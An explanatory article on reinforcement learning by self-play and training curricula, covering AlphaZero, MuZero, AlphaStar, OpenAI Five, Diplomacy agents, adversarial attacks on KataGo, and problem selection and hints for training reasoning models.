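| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
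| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | won 91.2% of games |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | won 61% of games |

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its 3-day run and 29 million in its 40-day run. It overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months, after 36 hours. In their 100-game match, AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs (Google's AI chips), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

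The two programs differed in their networks as well as in their use of human data. AlphaGo Zero's network had a newer layer design and a shared body for policy and value. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of both changes by training four kinds of network on the same self-play games. Each change added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The 100–0 score is therefore weak evidence of how much the expert games had helped or hurt.

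In a closer comparison, a network of the same design was trained to predict the moves in human games from an online Go server. It was better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, choosing the professional's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. This is good evidence that self-play outdoes pure imitation in Go, but it doesn't show whether a program that starts from human games and then continues with self-play would end up weaker. AlphaGo Master is closer to that case because it started on human data and then used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. In a tournament, Master was rated 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. However, Master also used hand-made features and an older way of evaluating positions, so the human data may not explain the difference.

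AlphaGo Zero still relied heavily on search after training. Without search, its network had a rating of 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program. The first AlphaGo had a similar rating, 3,144, but needed search to reach it. AlphaGo Zero's network had therefore learned much of what search found during training, but far from all of it.

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (*Science*, 2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game with almost identical settings. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about 4 hours. Training was this fast because 5,000 TPUs generated the games, and nine hours on 5,000 TPUs is equivalent to about five years on one. An earlier preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017),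 reports 44 million chess games in a 9-hour run, or more than 1,300 per second.

In chess, AlphaZero beat Stockfish convincingly but by a modest margin. It scored 57%, counting a draw as half a point, which is a lead of about 50 Elo points. In the preprint's match, each side had one minute per move and Stockfish had only 1 GB of memory for storing positions. The *Science* paper used tournament-style time limits and hardware, and added matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, which AlphaZero also won. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, and still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

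### What people still supplied

The papers describe this learning as *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate, but also list the knowledge the program was given. The most important item is a perfect copy of the rules, which the program uses to find the legal moves, work out the position after each one, and tell when a game is over and who has won. Training depends on doing this with little computation because the number of simulations is so large. If an AlphaGo Zero game lasts about 200 moves, 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move come to roughly 1.6 trillion simulations.

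The reward was also exact, because nobody disputes the result of a finished game. Essays are harder to score, as are even mathematical answers in awkward notation. DeepMind still had to choose a scoring convention for Go, because the usual human rules don't give a clear score if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. It also declared very long games of chess and shogi drawn.

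The network's structure fitted the board. For Go, its input was a 19 × 19 grid and its layers detected local patterns, which suits a game about neighbouring stones. AlphaGo Zero also used the symmetry of the Go board to turn each position into eight. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, since chess isn't symmetrical in the same way, and it still beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero. The encoding of chess moves also seemed to matter little. When Silver and colleagues replaced their structured encoding with a plain list of moves, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost the same. The programs started without openings or piece values, and nobody specified which features of a position were important.

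### MuZero: search without the rules

In many tasks, nobody can write down what will happen after each action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that keeps AlphaZero's search but replaces the rules used in that search with a learned model.

The first part of MuZero's network turns the board, or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A second part predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward from a hidden state and a possible action. A third part gives the move probabilities and value, as in AlphaZero. The search uses these hidden states instead of real positions. During training, the program takes part of an actual game, feeds in the actions played, and compares its predicted rewards, values and move probabilities with the recorded targets. A hidden state only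 has to contain what is useful for planning, so it doesn't need to correspond to a picture of the board.

MuZero remained superhuman at chess, shogi and Go, and reached the state of the art on a set of Atari video games, where AlphaZero's method would have needed a simulator to search with. It still trained on games played by the real rules, with the environment providing the legal moves in the current position and the winner. A program can therefore plan without being given the rules, provided it can collect a great deal of experience from an environment that follows them.

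### Chess engines since AlphaZero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so volunteers rebuilt it as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that began in 2018 and uses the same training method. Its self-play games run on volunteers' computers. In 2019 it beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the best-known competition between chess programs.

In 2020 Stockfish's developers also added a small neural network that could evaluate millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. In 2024 they removed the last of the hand-written evaluation that human experts had refined for years. Stockfish has since won most of the major engine competitions and is generally considered the strongest chess program, with Leela usually close behind.

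Stockfish still searches very differently from AlphaZero. It uses *alpha-beta* search, which assumes the best reply at every step and skips lines that can't affect the choice. Alpha-beta can carry a single large error to the top of the tree, whereas AlphaZero averages many evaluations, so its neural network's errors partly cancel out. Silver and colleagues suggested that averaging might therefore suit neural networks better. Stockfish's success in chess shows that alpha-beta also works very well with a neural network if the network is fast.

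Most of the chess knowledge in both engines now comes from self-play. Leela generates its own training games, and Stockfish, the strongest engine, trains its networks largely on data from those games, which its documentation credits. Programmers still come up with most changes to Stockfish's search code, but self-play determines which ones are kept. Volunteers' computers play the new version against the old one, often for tens of thousands of games, before the developers accept a change.

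## Games where self-play needed human data or other additions

In chess and Go, programs that learned to beat their earlier versions also got better against other opponents. That doesn't happen in every game. Developers training programs for StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy supplemented self-play with human data or other techniques. Even in Go, self-play left programs with a serious weakness that went unnoticed for years.

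### When beating yourself means getting better

Chess and Go are two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a strategy, which may involve choosing moves at random, that no opponent can beat on average if the players take turns going first. When both players use such a strategy, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Self-play can therefore aim for a strategy that works against every opponent. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player in this way, because the result also depends on how the others treat each other.

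Self-play also needs strategies to be mostly *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors lacks this property. If a learner starts by always playing rock and repeatedly switches to the best response to its current policy, it will move to always playing paper, then scissors, and return to rock after three rounds. Each new policy wins every game against its predecessor but loses every game against the policy before that, so the learner makes no overall progress.

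*Fictitious play*, an idea from the 1950s, trains the learner against the whole history of play instead of only the latest policy. In rock-paper-scissors, after one round of rock and one of paper, the best reply to that even mix is paper, which wins half its games and draws the rest. The learner's latest choice keeps changing, but over a long history the shares of rock, paper and scissors approach the equilibrium of one third each.

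### The spinning top

In most games that people play, some strategies are stronger overall than others, but strategies of similar strength can beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) pictures the strategies of such a game as a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and the width at each height represents how many strategies form these cycles. The top is narrow at the upper end, where play is nearly perfect, and at the lower end, where players are trying to lose. It is wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another.

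The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In the proof, each strategy has its own number, which the player signals through the placement of early stones. A table specifies which number should win each pairing, and the two players steer the game to that result. With 1,000 bits to signal, the table can arrange $2^{1000}$ strategies in one cycle. Nobody would play Go this way, but a learner that only has to beat its last opponent could in principle cycle through strategies for a very long time.

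A population of opponents can prevent this. In a simplified version of the spinning top, strategies form layers. Each strategy beats every strategy in the layers below it, and cycles occur only within a layer. If the population contains a whole layer, a new strategy that beats every member must come from a higher one. For example, rock, paper and scissors form a single layer. A learner that only has to beat scissors can go back to rock, but one that has to beat all three cannot use any of them.

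In practice the population may not need to be very large. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the spinning-top shape in human games from two chess servers, and no cluster of similarly strong strategies contains many more than 50. *JiangJun* (2023) finds the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. However, human games include only the strategies that people choose to play, so they can miss unusual ones that a learning program might discover.

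### AlphaStar: human replays and a league of opponents

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings while seeing only part of the map. A player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) was the first program to reach Grandmaster, the highest league of human players.

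Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why plain exploration works poorly in this game. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more often if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, so the reward discourages the first steps towards what might be a better strategy. To find out that aircraft are useful, the policy would have to carry out a long and precise sequence of actions by chance.

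AlphaStar therefore began by imitating 971,000 games played by people in the top 22%. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty held it close to the imitated policy. Some of the time it also earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed the first 20 buildings and units. Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses of human data in a simplified setting with one map, one race (the faction a player controls) and a limited training budget:

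| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| Plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| Plus strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |

On the same scale, a bot that does nothing rates 0 and the game's built-in "Very Easy" bot rates 418, so without human data the learner couldn't match even a very weak scripted player. More training might have helped, so the test doesn't prove that human data is indispensable. But human data did more than give AlphaStar a good start. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points, and continuing to pull AlphaStar towards human play during that training added another 520.

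The other addition was a *league* of opponents, made up of twelve learning agents and frozen copies of their earlier versions. Three *main agents*, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and most of the rest against past players, choosing a past opponent $B$ with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{(1-w_B)^p}{\sum_C (1-w_C)^p}$$

where $w_B$ is the agent's win rate against $B$, and a larger $p$ puts more weight on difficult opponents. With $p=2$ and three opponents whom the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it would play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

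Three *main exploiters* were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, and six *league exploiters* were trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. An exploiter didn't have to be good at StarCraft in general. Once it found a winning trick or ran out of time, a frozen copy of it was added to the league, and the main agents had to learn to beat that copy. The exploiter was then often reset to the policy learned by imitation to look for another trick.

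In the simplified setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play was rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 for training against a mix of current and past opponents. But its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that also trained against those versions. Among the full league's agents for one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles of three agents that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

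After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. It played anonymously, so its opponents had little chance to study it for weaknesses.

### OpenAI Five: dense reward and a great deal of computing

In Dota 2, two teams of five "heroes" each try to destroy the other's base. The program OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It learned without imitating human games or using a league of exploiters. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

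OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per game, so a single reward at the end would have given little information about which were good. The developers added rewards for things that human players generally consider useful. Each hero got 5 points for a win, 0.006 for each unit of gold it earned and 2.25 when its team destroyed an outer tower, and lost 1 point when it died. Early in a game, earning 1,000 gold was worth 6 points to a hero, more than winning. To keep the contest zero-sum, the system subtracted the enemy team's average reward. It also shrank every reward except the one for winning as the game went on, because heroes collect gold and kills much faster late in the game.

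A further rule dealt with teamwork. If a hero earned $\rho_i$ and the team average was $\bar\rho$, the hero received

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

The *team spirit* parameter $\tau$ rose from 0.3, where heroes learned mainly from their own successes, to 1, where they shared all rewards equally.

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment that rewarded the agent only for the final result. The agent learned much more slowly but still reached a rating of 155. A scripted bot rates about 100 on the same scale, the program that beat the champions rates 254, and a lead of about 8 points means winning 80% of games. Dense reward therefore made learning more efficient but wasn't essential for playing fairly well. Nobody ran the experiment long enough to find out whether rewarding only the final result could produce a champion.

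The developers randomised the heroes and their items in training so that the program would meet many different situations. The item changes were based on statistics from human games, which was the only use of human data. The developers also wrote fixed rules for buying items and choosing which abilities to upgrade, and they limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes.

Training took 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months, or roughly $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Much of this compute was used while the developers were still modifying the program. A second run, which used the final setup from the start, took only 150 petaflop/s-days and produced a system that beat the original in more than 98% of games.

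OpenAI then opened the program to the public, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including the many that its opponents abandoned. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once, which suggests that it still had weaknesses determined opponents could find.

### Diplomacy: a strong player with the wrong conventions

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They write their orders at the same time, and a unit often needs another player's support to succeed. Only one player can win outright, but two players can help each other at the expense of a third. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

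In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, without human data. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ legal combinations of orders, and in one position only two of them would dislodge an important enemy unit. Random sampling would find one of the two about once in a million tries. DORA instead takes promising combinations, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and keeps the changes that improve the result. It then approximates an equilibrium among the candidates and trains its network on the outcome.

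DORA became superhuman in a two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, DORA and an agent whose training had started from human games each played well only among copies of itself. The agent trained from human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, and a single DORA did worse than the six copies of that agent it played against.

Driving has the same structure. If everyone drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right, and vice versa, so both conventions are equilibria. But even a perfect left-hand driver would drive badly where everyone else keeps right. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play may settle on conventions that don't fit human ones, and so may be insufficient for superhuman Diplomacy. Their test used agents built from human data instead of people, so it is indirect evidence about human games. Even so,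 more self-play wouldn't obviously fix the problem, because nothing in self-play reveals which convention people use.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) combines learning with a pull towards human behaviour. A standard way to do this is to maximise expected value minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from a model of human play, $h$. The best policy is then

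$$\pi(a) \propto h(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B has a slightly higher value, 0.6 against 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the policy still chooses A about 77% of the time, while with $\lambda = 0.02$ it chooses A only 6% of the time. If the two values are equal, the policy simply follows the human convention. The choice of $\lambda$ is thus a compromise between playing like a person and playing for the highest estimated value.

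Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, used both self-play and human data to outperform human players in the full game of Diplomacy, which includes negotiation.

### KataGo: a superhuman program that loses to a weak one

Self-play left weaknesses even in Go, which has two players with opposed interests and where AlphaZero's method had produced programs far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a superhuman setting. Training the opponent took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a high-end home computer.

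The adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to a strong version of KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version that did no search, then against stronger versions as it improved.

Researchers first trained an adversary that made KataGo pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules. After they blocked this with a hand-written rule, a second adversary exploited a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method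 from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help.

The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. This is another rock-paper-scissors cycle. In the layered version of the spinning top, all three would have to share a layer. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that play becomes mostly transitive at high levels of skill. Alternatively, KataGo may be much further from perfect play than its results against ordinary opponents suggest.

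KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained the trick. This stopped the original adversary but not new ones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One was to train KataGo over nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The other was to train a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network.

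| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions, December 2023 | New trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Special positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
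| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds let the defender resist a new attack with much less search than the undefended KataGo needed. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the defender ran 4,096 simulations. But training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders, so covering every variation would take a lot of computing.

The vision transformer result suggests that the type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may never create the positions that expose a shared mistake. Search can't fully compensate if the network misjudges the positions that the search reaches.

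### Later attempts to stop the cycling

Tseng and colleagues suggest two alternatives to ordinary self-play. One is *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which keeps a population of policies, works out a good mixture of them, and trains a new policy to beat that mixture. The other, used in the 2022 program DeepNash, adds a penalty that steers self-play towards an equilibrium. This method works in Stratego, a board game that has hidden pieces and is far larger than Go.

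*GARIP* (2026) tests a related penalty, which pulls the learner towards a running average of its past policies. In Connect Four and Othello, where plain self-play cycles, the penalty made the final policy harder for a newly trained opponent to beat. In a small piece-dropping game without such cycles, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit, and the penalty weakened play.

Training against a population of opponents also helps, but it doesn't remove every weakness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a fighting game, league training and PSRO produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. Human players could still beat these policies fairly consistently by defending and landing low kicks at the right moment.

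## Curricula that keep problems at the right difficulty

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so the games stay close. A mathematics problem stays the same, so the learner may always fail it at first and always solve it later. The learner can learn from the reward only in between, when it solves the problem only some of the time. A curriculum is meant to schedule each task for that period.

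### What counts as a curriculum

A curriculum only chooses which tasks the learner practises and when. Developers often combine it with other techniques. Filtering permanently removes tasks, for example because their answer keys are wrong. Reward shaping keeps the tasks but changes how they are scored, as when OpenAI rewarded Dota 2 heroes for earning gold. Showing solutions gives the learner help with how to do a task, either as text to imitate or as a hint in the prompt. If a method uses several of these techniques and the model improves, the curriculum may not be the cause.

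*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separates the effects of ordering and filtering data in pretraining, where there is no reward. The researchers took the text that a curriculum had used up to its best point, shuffled it, and trained a new model on it. This model beat one trained on the full data in random order, so leaving out the most difficult text helped. A model trained on the same text in curriculum order did better still, so the order helped too.

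Experiments on later stages of training are less encouraging. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compares easy-to-hard ordering with random order on synthetic deduction tasks, using the same training budget, and reports no consistent advantage for easy-to-hard, whether the models learned from worked examples or from reward. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) tests three open models on mathematical reasoning and reports that order affected the results, but no order was best everywhere. Starting with easy problems worked better for stronger models on simpler tasks, while starting with hard ones often worked better for weaker models and harder tasks. A fixed order may be a poor guide because reinforcement learning depends on how often the particular model succeeds at that point in its training.

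### Why a 50% success rate gives the most signal

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and gets a reward $r$ of 1 or 0. Since $r^2 = r$, the variance of the reward is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - \mathbb{E}[r]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, the highest value it can take. When $p$ is 1% it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller.

The variance matters because it limits the gradient. For one problem, the policy gradient is the average of $(r-p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ over the model's answers $y$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, gives

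$$\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p \rVert^2 \;\le\; p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \rVert^2$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient raises $p$ by about $\eta \lVert \nabla_\theta\, p \rVert^2$. The squared norm is at most $p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2$, where $p(1-p)$ is the variance of success and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to its sampled answer. If the expectation is similar for two problems, the maximum gain from one step is about 25 times greater at $p = 50\%$ than at $p = 1\%$. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Foster and colleagues that also bounds the expected improvement by the variance of success.

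GRPO gives a rare success extra weight, but at a 1% success rate, most groups of eight answers contain no success. Still, a small gain in ability quickly makes hard problems more useful for training. Raising the success rate from 1% to 2% nearly doubles the share of groups that contain both right and wrong answers, from 7.7% to 14.9%.

### Problems of medium difficulty that teach nothing

The inequality sets only an upper limit, and a problem can fall far below it. Suppose the task is to guess a coin toss. The success rate is 50% and the reward variance is as high as possible, but the reward does not depend on what the model writes, so the average gradient is zero. A curriculum that looked only for a 50% success rate would choose this task forever.

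A model can also learn a task without learning anything useful for other tasks. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, trained a language model on two problems at a time, one very hard and one easy. In one run the easy problem resembled the hard one, as measured by text similarity, and in another it didn't. The unrelated problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while the related problem slowed it much less. The model started with similar success rates on both easy problems, so the success rate can't explain this difference.

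### Automatic curricula in simulated worlds

In simulated worlds, a program can create and test new tasks with few resources. One way to generate harder tasks is to let agents create them for each other. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 at each moment when the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team was rewarded for using objects.

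After about 25 million games of simulated hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Ten million games later, the hiders were taking the ramps away and locking them in place. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the shelter, which the simulated physics happened to allow, and the hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building. The designers had fixed the physics, the objects, the ability to grab and lock things, the scoring, and a preparation period when the seekers couldn't move. The agents' training was only partly useful elsewhere, as they learned better than both comparison groups on three of five new tests.

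In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained two-legged walkers to cross terrain. POET creates new terrains by randomly changing existing ones, for instance by widening a gap or raising a stump. It keeps a new terrain only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 points on it, which excludes terrains that are still too hard or already easy. Wang, Lehman and colleagues also tried a more direct curriculum that moved gradually from flat ground towards a target terrain POET had produced, but it failed to reach the hardest targets.

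Useful practice sometimes came from unexpected terrain. One walker had learned to cross flat ground by dragging a knee. POET moved a copy of it to terrain with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. When POET moved the copy back to flat ground, it did better than the original. A curriculum that dropped flat ground as soon as the walker could cross it would have missed this improvement. POET's designers fixed the walker's body, the reward for moving forward, the kinds of obstacle and the two score limits.

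Score limits can still let through a task like the coin toss. PAIRED, a method that Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), compares two learners instead. A third network designs mazes, and both learners try to solve them. The designer's reward is an estimate of *regret*:

$$\text{Regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist})$$

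Here $U$ is a learner's score. The protagonist is the agent being trained for later use, and the antagonist works with the designer. The regret is 0 if a wall blocks the only route to the goal, because both learners score 0, and also if the maze is trivial, because both score 1. A maze that the antagonist solves 80% of the time and the protagonist 30% has a regret of 0.5. The designer therefore looks for mazes that are known to be solvable but the protagonist hasn't mastered. If a coin toss decided the outcome, both learners would average 0.5 and the regret would be 0, even though the variance in scores would be at its highest.

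Protagonists trained with PAIRED sometimes solved complicated mazes they had never seen. Agents trained on random mazes, or on mazes designed only to defeat them, mostly failed. PAIRED can still overlook a good maze if the antagonist fails to solve it too. The researchers fixed the grid size, the number of wall blocks and the goal of reaching a target square.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) applied automatic selection to a far larger set of tasks, in DeepMind's XLand. Each task combines a 3D landscape, some objects, other players and a goal, such as being near a purple ball. The agent trained on a task only if it rarely scored highly, it usually did better than a crude control policy, and the control policy did badly. The second condition excluded impossible tasks, and the third excluded tasks that needed no skill.

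DeepMind's later agent, AdA, offers a clearer test of task selection because its researchers compared several selection rules on the same set of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that two automatic rules outperformed random sampling. One compared the agent with a policy that did nothing, and the other repeated tasks with high estimated regret. For both XLand and AdA, people wrote the landscape generator and the vocabulary of goals, so the curriculum could choose only from the tasks these allowed.

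### Choosing problems for reasoning models

A common curriculum for reasoning models is a filter that runs again at every training step. For example, the DAPO team's *dynamic sampling* discards a problem for that step if the model's attempts at it are all correct or all wrong. Because the filter always tests the current model, mastered problems drop out and hard ones enter once an attempt succeeds.

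The filter accepts a wide range of difficulty, since a problem with only one correct answer in 16 passes. The extra sampling may add little time because, as the DAPO team points out, a few very long answers often determine how long each training step takes. In the team's tests, the run with the filter reached the same performance sooner than the run without it.

Other developers keep only problems within a narrower range of success rates. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *EvoCoT* that this throws away hard problems the model could still learn from. After reinforcement learning on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, their Qwen2.5-7B model still failed 8.8% of the GSM8K training problems and 22.0% of the MATH ones.

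Problems that are too hard for a model may not become useful for training just because the model improves. Zhu and Han found that the small model Qwen3-1.7B failed 147 of 2,000 problems in all 64 attempts on each. After they trained it on the full set with ordinary GRPO for 1,200 steps, it still failed more than three quarters of those 147 problems in all eight new attempts.

### Adding easier problems

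In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on a simple puzzle. The model received a list of connections in a star-shaped network and had to give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. It never found the path in the hard version, where the star has ten branches, each ten nodes long.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, as expected. Two methods that assign credit to individual steps also failed, as did one that encourages variety among the attempts. The credit-assignment methods compare the chance of success before and after each step, and here both chances were zero. Using a stronger model to estimate those chances gave the learner a signal, but its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. All four methods worked on star graphs with three branches of three nodes,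 where the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

Adding an equal number of stars with five branches of five nodes worked on the hard version. With the same training algorithm, the model eventually solved the large stars. Two other kinds of easy puzzle didn't help. When the easy stars had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches before answering. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the endpoint in the list and didn't learn to backtrack. In both cases the average reward stuck near 0.5, since the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half.

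A mixture of all four sizes also worked, so the developers didn't have to know beforehand which easy puzzles would help. Nobody put the puzzles in order. The zero-advantage rule partly does this automatically, because puzzles the model can't solve have no effect on the policy until practice on easier ones leads to a first success. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore see the mixture as an implicit curriculum. They tested one small model on one artificial task, and they leave open whether the result carries over to mathematics or programming.

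### Hints from a partial solution

In mathematics, Qu and colleagues got a much less favourable result from adding easy problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Adding easier problems, which the model solved about 30% of the time, reduced its progress on the hard ones. They attribute this to *ray interference*, in which updates concentrate on the problems where the model has started earning reward and hold back learning on the rest.

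The two results may be compatible, because the same procedure solves large and small stars, whereas two competition problems may have almost nothing in common. This explanation also fits the two-problem experiment, in which an unrelated easy problem did the most damage.

POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) uses hints to get a model's first successes on hard problems. For each problem, the researchers take a human-written solution and find the shortest opening part that lets the model succeed at least once. They add this part to the prompt and tell the model to continue from it. Half of the training prompts include such a hint, and half contain only the hard problem. The model trains only on its own continuation, not on the hint's text, and it gets no hints in the final test.

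| Training problems | Hard set, one attempt | Hard set, within 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

HMMT, a separate mathematics competition, is the better test of general ability because the model had trained on the hard set. Easy problems improved HMMT scores, even though they hurt progress on the hard set. Hints added another 3.4 points. The second row shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can make some progress on problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row. A success rate too low to show up in 128 attempts can still produce an occasional success over a long training run.

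Practice with hints also helps the model solve problems without them. Qu and colleagues think this happens because the model often goes back over the hint and reworks it, so it also practises from positions it could have reached alone. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to anything in the hint. Its results with hints improved, but it solved fewer problems without them.

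Training the model to imitate the complete human solutions left it with a success rate of only 2.0% on the hard set and lowered its success rate on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 33.9%. By contrast, *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) reports that imitation helped agents that act in simulated environments with advice from a teacher. Performance collapsed in all six environments when the agents stopped imitating the teacher's actions, even though the teacher still guided them during training. An agent may need to copy its teacher first if, unlike a language model, it can't already follow hints.

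### Starting near the solution

A *reverse curriculum* starts the model close to the end of a solution and gradually moves the starting point back. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. Starting from the beginning, it succeeds in 0.6% of attempts ($0.6^{10}$), and only about 5% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. With the first eight steps given, it succeeds 36% of the time, and about 97% of groups contain both a success and a failure. Once the model is reliable on the last two steps, it can practise the last three.

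Zhu and Han used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write solutions to the 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B couldn't solve. With no hint, Qwen solved 2.2% of them within eight attempts. With a quarter of the solution as a hint, it solved 34.0%; with half, 53.6%; and with the full solution, 85.4%.

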